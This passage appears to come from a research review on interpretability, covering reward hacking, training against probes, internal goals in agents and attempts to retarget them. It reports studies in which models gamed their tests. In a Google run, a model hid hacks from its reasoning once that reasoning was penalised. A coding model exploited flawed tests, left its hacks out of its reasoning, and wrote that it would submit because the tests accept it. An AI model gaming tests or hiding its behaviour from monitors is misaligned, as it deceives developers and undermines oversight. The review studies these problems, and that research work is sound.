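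The existing experiments are somewhat encouraging. In RLFR, the probe for false claims detected about 62% of them before training and 61% afterwards. The reward probes selected responses equally well when applied to the original model or the trained one. After using probes to train a model, Wehner and Fritz could still train accurate new ones. But a new probe of the same kind is a weak substitute for an independent test, and neither false claims nor toxicity is the kind of hidden goal that worries the critics.

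Nanda expects that developers who keep one probe fixed during training can usually train a new one that works afterwards. He is more worried about updating the probe repeatedly, for instance every 100 steps, because this pushes the model towards representing the concept in a way that no probe can read. A commenter asked why one round of updating should be acceptable but further rounds not. Nanda answered that repetition applies much more pressure, but no experiment described here settles the question.

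Another commenter pointed out that a standard reward model is much like a probe, since it usually applies a linear function to a network's final activations. Developers have used such models for years without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is normally separate from the policy, so this precedent mainly supports reading features from a frozen copy.

People also disagree about what would happen if the research succeeded. Nanda thinks frontier companies would find these methods inconvenient to add to their training systems and would adopt them only for a large benefit. One commenter estimated the changes would take a few days. Another feared companies would use any method that appeared to solve reward hacking unless someone had already proved that it damaged their tests. On that view, research into training on internals could do harm before anyone knows how to check the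 results.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google illustrates the critics' fear. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

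During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, the number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

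Activations might respond differently, because a model can easily change the words in its reasoning, while its activations also have to support its other abilities. RLFR avoids direct pressure on the policy's activations by using those of a frozen copy, but this limits what it can reward. The copy can represent whether a claim is false, or whether the record of a cleaning job indicates dirt under the rug, but not why the trained model acted as it did, because the copy receives only the result. Detecting a model that behaves well only when watched, which is Nanda's example, requires examining the activations of the model itself, where training on the probe is most likely to make the probe unreliable as a test.

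## Detecting and changing what an agent internally pursues

To find out why the trained cleaning robot left dirt under a rug, researchers have to look for an internal objective, which the robot may not have. If they find a bad one, they have to change it without destroying the robot's other abilities.

### Representing a goal and pursuing it

Suppose a probe can read from the robot's activations whether a room is clean. The robot might use this information to choose actions that lead to clean rooms, use it in some other way, or not use it at all.

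| Claim | Evidence it needs | A robot for which nothing stronger is true |
|---|---|---|
| The robot represents cleanliness | A probe reads it better from the activations than from the raw camera image | It predicts what the owner will say about the room but ignores this when it acts |
| The representation affects what the robot does | Changing it changes the behaviour, and random changes of the same size do not | It puts the mop down, out of habit, whenever the "clean" feature is active |
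| The robot chooses actions because they lead to clean rooms | It finds new means when the old ones fail, and new means to a new goal when only the goal changes | |

Suppressing the "clean" feature in a robot that mops out of habit would make it scrub forever, so the feature affects its behaviour. That doesn't show that the robot pursues clean rooms. If the head fell off the mop, it would keep pushing the handle around, whereas a robot that pursued clean rooms would look for a cloth.

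In symbols, an agent that pursues a goal $g$ picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[U_g(\text{outcome}) \mid a\big],$$

where $U_g$ measures how well an outcome serves $g$ and the expectation comes from the agent's own beliefs. Knowledge of what people value can improve the expectation, because people's reactions are part of the outcome, without having any place in $U_g$. A con artist needs an accurate idea of what the victim cares about. Finding human values inside an AI therefore doesn't show that it pursues them.

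An agent's behaviour is often not enough to identify its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and that an agent with a bad goal may behave well when that is useful to it. They cite a 2016 result that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but this result assumes that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and that the experimenter can put it in any environment.

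### Plans inside a game-playing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so planning helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trying moves and receiving rewards, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

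Researchers trained probes on an agent that plays a box-pushing game to predict, for each square, from which side the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Probes that read only the network's activations for that square did far better than probes that read the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

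To test whether these plans affected behaviour, they built 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent to walk, and in the other 200 they were for it to push a box along. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for an arrow to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size.

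| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random disturbances varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some redirected the agent fairly often. The probe directions still worked much better on average, especially in the last layer. This is good evidence that the agent acts on its plans.

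The interventions changed the agent's route but not its goal, and they counted as successes only if the boxes still ended up on the targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) partly explains how such a network plans. Certain connections extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that erase the last few steps, so an alternative route can emerge. The target squares are thus part of the planning process, and nothing in these results suggests a separate place in the network where someone could write in a different goal.

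### Mistaken beliefs and different goals

A language model's activations can encode a map in a form that linear probes read poorly. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Linear probes recovered the contents of only 20–39% of squares from the activations, depending on the size of the grid, but small two-layer networks recovered 69–75%. The recovered maps usually marked the true goal square as the goal, but also marked many of its neighbours.

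According to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster, many of the model's bad moves would have been optimal if the recovered map had been correct. The researchers conclude that mistaken beliefs explain these errors better than a lack of commitment to the goal. Similarly, a robot that leaves dirt behind may be committed to cleaning but believe that the floor is already clean. The recovered maps explained the most moves when the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions for the model and the goal. This weakens the evidence, because with that many candidates it is easier to find one that justifies almost any move.

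The model's behaviour in another of their experiments looks more like pursuit of a second goal. They put a key in the grid when there was no door to open. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The prompt explained what keys were for, so the model may have treated the key as useful, or it may have had a habit of collecting keys. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

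The results also depended on when the researchers read the activations. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the overall accuracy of the recovered maps fell from 75% to 60% and longer plans became harder to read, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A developer who looked only at the activations just before an action might therefore learn what the model was about to do but miss the information that explained it.

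### Signals that predict reward

An agent that compares plans needs to estimate how well each will turn out. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such estimates in models solving problems with checkable answers. They define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will reach the correct result if it continues. They trained a small network to predict this value from one layer's activations, then discarded the inputs it relied on least. Fewer than 1% of the activations were enough to predict the value, and the researchers call these "value neurons".

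By analogy with the brain, they use the name "dopamine neurons" for a similarly small set that tracks changes in value,

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the answer after $t$ paragraphs and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, discounts later success. If $\gamma = 1$ and a paragraph raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, then $\delta_t = 0.5$. In their examples, the activity of these neurons rose when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a logical error.

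Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons lowered scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 points but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

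The model clearly depends on these neurons, but not necessarily because they predict reward. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons overlap with unusually large activations. Removing those might damage the model for other reasons. General damage could also affect reasoning more than recall, because an error in any of the many steps of reasoning can spoil the answer. Even if the neurons do predict reward, that doesn't show that the model wants it, just as a student can predict an exam mark without caring about it. A more direct test would raise the value signal after a bad step and see whether the model became more likely to continue from that step than to correct it.

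Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's activations reflect the feedback it received. They trained small language models to write positive text, using the sum of human ratings of individual words, each from −4 to 4, as the reward. To estimate the feedback implied by the activations, they replaced a neutral word such as "okay" with "great" or "awful" and measured how far the activations moved, giving movements caused by negative words a negative sign. They trained a probe to predict these numbers and compared its predictions with the ratings.

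The probes' scores matched people's ratings poorly. For example, people rated "precious" at 2.7, but one model's probe gave it −0.81. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.02 and 0.09 for the three models. Even at 0.09, the probe and the ratings put two random words in the same order only about 55% of the time. But the probes got the sign right for 76–92% of words. The models may have learned whether words were good or bad but not how good or bad, or the probes may have been too crude to detect the difference.

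The probes were at least 99.8% accurate in tasks where the feedback only distinguished better answers from worse ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers based the sign of each training label on the kind of text it came from, so the probes mainly had to tell the two kinds apart. A language model may represent that difference before it receives any feedback, and the baseline in the word experiment was an untrained probe, not the original model. Removing features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the positive-text task lowered one model's average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 and another's from 2.07 to 1.96. It did not change the third model's average reward.

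### A model that learned what its tests accept

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracked a model's knowledge of its reward throughout training. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and rewarded it according to the share of tests its programs passed in an incomplete set with known flaws. They used a complete set, kept out of training, to measure whether the programs actually worked.

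The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86, but the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of solutions were hacks, meaning they passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of the complete set.

The researchers use the name PRIME, after the paper's title, for a capability with three parts: assessing whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass. They measured each part in three ways. Two other AI models scored the reasoning the model wrote during training. The same two models scored its answers to direct questions about a fixed collection of solutions. The researchers also looked for each part in the model's activations just before it answered those questions.

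For the activations, they took the questions on which a late version of the model had scored at least 4 out of 5 and those on which it had scored 1 or less. The direction for each part of PRIME is the difference between the average activations in the two groups:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} h_i.$$

Here $h_i$ denotes the activations for question $i$, and $P$ and $N$ are the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. On new questions, these directions separated high scores from the rest with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. The researchers then used the same directions to measure earlier versions of the model.

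| Part of PRIME | Appears in activations | Appears in answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing correctness | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Explaining the gap between them | Step 96 | Step 103 |

Sustained hacking (a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations) did not begin until about step 164. The direct questions also revealed more than the model's written reasoning did. That reasoning omitted about a third of the explanations of how a wrong solution could pass.

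The order needs careful interpretation because the scoring rules for correctness reward a clear, well-argued assessment whether or not it is right. At step 40, after the assessment of correctness had supposedly appeared, the model's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong. The model seems to have learned to make assessments early but learned to recognise these failures much later.

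### Forecasting reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues combined the direct questions into one score, the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three parts. This score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. To check whether the score gave any information beyond the model's behaviour, they sorted 200 earlier versions of the model by score and by how often each version was already hacking. The table gives the rate of hacking 20 steps later.

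| Hacking now | Low PRIME score | Medium PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A version that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than one that already hacked fairly often but had a low score. A developer could treat a high score as a warning to repair the tests. But the comparison does not account for training time. Versions with high scores tended to come later, so the number of training steps might predict some of the same increase. The 200 versions are also less informative than 200 separate training runs, because successive versions of a model are very similar.

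The score also tracked misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, explaining 77% of the variation between versions. The score rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did, which makes it more useful as a warning. But both rose during training, so neither the correlation nor the timing shows that one caused the other.

### An objective or only a capability

A software security reviewer would do well on all three parts of PRIME without wanting to exploit anything. Similarly, in a comparison of three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 had the highest PRIME score, 0.82, but hacked less than the other two.

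The researchers separated knowledge from behaviour more directly by copying the 14-billion-parameter model at step 180, when about 40% of its solutions were hacks, and changing its reward. With the complete tests as the reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they instead repaired only some of the flaws, the model switched to exploiting whichever flaw remained.

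Nobody told the model that the reward had changed, and its behaviour changed as training updated it. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was pursuing reward all along and behaved well only while good behaviour was rewarded. Training could have made certain ways of writing programs more or less common without changing the relevant knowledge. A better test would change only the model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues tried to do.

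Removing all three PRIME directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, and adding them increased hacking. Removing them barely changed accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator, which went from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction linked to coding success lowered it to 44%. The directions therefore affect behaviour and are not just a by-product of coding ability. Beigi and colleagues do not present removing them as a clean remedy. The model didn't start solving the problems properly, but produced more ordinary failures and fewer partly working solutions that passed the flawed tests.

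The result fits a capability that helps the model pass its tests, by honest or dishonest means, better than it fits a bad goal that was suppressing a good one. If the directions had contained such a goal, we would expect removing them to bring back good solutions. The best evidence for an objective is what the model wrote about one wrong solution late in training: "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." Here the model gives acceptance by the tests as its reason for submitting, but a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer.

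### Pointing a search at a chosen concept

If an agent did have a separate internal objective, developers might be able to replace it. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) calls this proposal "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the AI has an internal concept for something people would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends. It also assumes a general-purpose search process that can take a description of any goal and look for a way to achieve it. Developers would find both and connect the search to the concept.

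The cleaning robot's search might receive the goal "make the photograph look good". It would break this into smaller problems, such as fetching the mop, and call itself on each. Wentworth would change only the outermost goal, to "the room is clean". The robot would still fetch the mop but would no longer have a reason to push dirt under the rug.

Setting an AI's internal objective directly would remove the problem of inner alignment, but developers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth expects that they would have to express the goal in the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". They would probably have to redirect the AI's internal search repeatedly during training, before a misaligned AI could emerge. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly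 wrong goal could be disastrous.

*The pointer resolution problem* (2024) questions the first assumption. It accepts that an AI may have concepts for what people care about but warns that they could be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept of cleanliness might be good enough to predict an owner's complaints, yet a strong search could still find many strange situations that it counts as clean.

The assumption about search drew more criticism. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, who also worked on the shield-collecting agent, argued that searching through huge numbers of plans is inefficient. A trained system might instead consider ten plans and pick the best, so most of its behaviour would depend on how it came up with those ten. If the robot has learned to come up only with ways to tidy what the camera can see, it will still choose among those even when its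 search aims for a clean room.

Wentworth replied that a search can use shortcuts that work for many goals. For example, someone in a maze can ignore the walls and judge how promising a path is by the straight-line distance to the destination, wherever that is. People also take on very different tasks at work, which suggests they have a search process that can accept new goals. Shah came to think that a search that calls itself on smaller problems was a plausible design, but still expected real systems to rely more on habits suited to their training.

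Another commenter pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised ways of judging whether a position is likely to win. If someone told it to keep as many pawns as possible, those judgements would be of little use. A redirected AI might similarly be much worse at its new goal than at its old one, and lose to rivals that had kept their original goals. Others answered that a system capable enough to be dangerous must be able to handle many goals, and that it could be good enough at the new one if competition is not too fierce. Shah also noted that the proposal needs very good tools for reading a network, while partial tools can already improve other methods. For example, they could help one AI point out that another is thinking about something dangerous.

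### What happened when researchers tried to redirect agents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the maze agent that had learned to go to the corner where the cheese was during training, and not always to the cheese itself. They found that it pursued both. They looked at the squares where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner, and used three distances to predict which way the agent would go. Their predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close by.

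Halfway through the agent's network, 11 of the 128 grids of activations tracked where the cheese was. Replacing the activations in these 11 grids with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The grids therefore affected behaviour mainly by representing where the cheese was.

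The researchers then raised one activation out of 32,768, at a place they chose. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese, but places far from the usual path to the corner were harder to reach. With the cheese removed from the maze, the average probability per step of going straight to the chosen square was 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed all 11 grids. At 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong turn less than 3% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

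Mini and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a network's activations while it runs. They computed a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If each vector simply set how strongly the agent pursued something, both adding and subtracting it should have changed the agent's behavior. The cheese vector seems to act more on the network's perception of the maze, since subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

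This network could already navigate to a marked location, and the researchers changed which location was marked. They did not give it a new kind of goal, such as avoiding cheese. Steering in language models has similar limits. The PRIME directions changed how often a model hacked but did not make it aim for correct programs, and persona features can change a model's general character without specifying what it should achieve.

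*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a direct attempt to carry out Wentworth's proposal. The study used a network with 5 million parameters that had learned to play Craftax, a simplified version of Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The game rewards many achievements, some of which require others first, so the author hoped the agent had learned a search that could accept different goals.

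Probes on the agent's activations could predict which achievement it would complete next, but probes that read the game state directly did about as well. The activation probes therefore gave no evidence that the agent represents a goal separately. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. The agent could still encode a goal in a more complicated way, since the probes were linear and the author had to guess which goals to look for.

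Changing the network's weights, the multipliers that training adjusts, worked better. The author trained copies of the agent with a single new reward, such as killing cows or making torches, and then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task. Weights for two tasks could mostly be combined, and the agent then pursued both. The author interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular tasks, not as settings for a general search, so it is unclear how to use them to give the agent an arbitrary goal. Finding the weights also required a reward for each new task, so a developer who can't write a reward for clean rooms could not use this method to make a robot pursue them.
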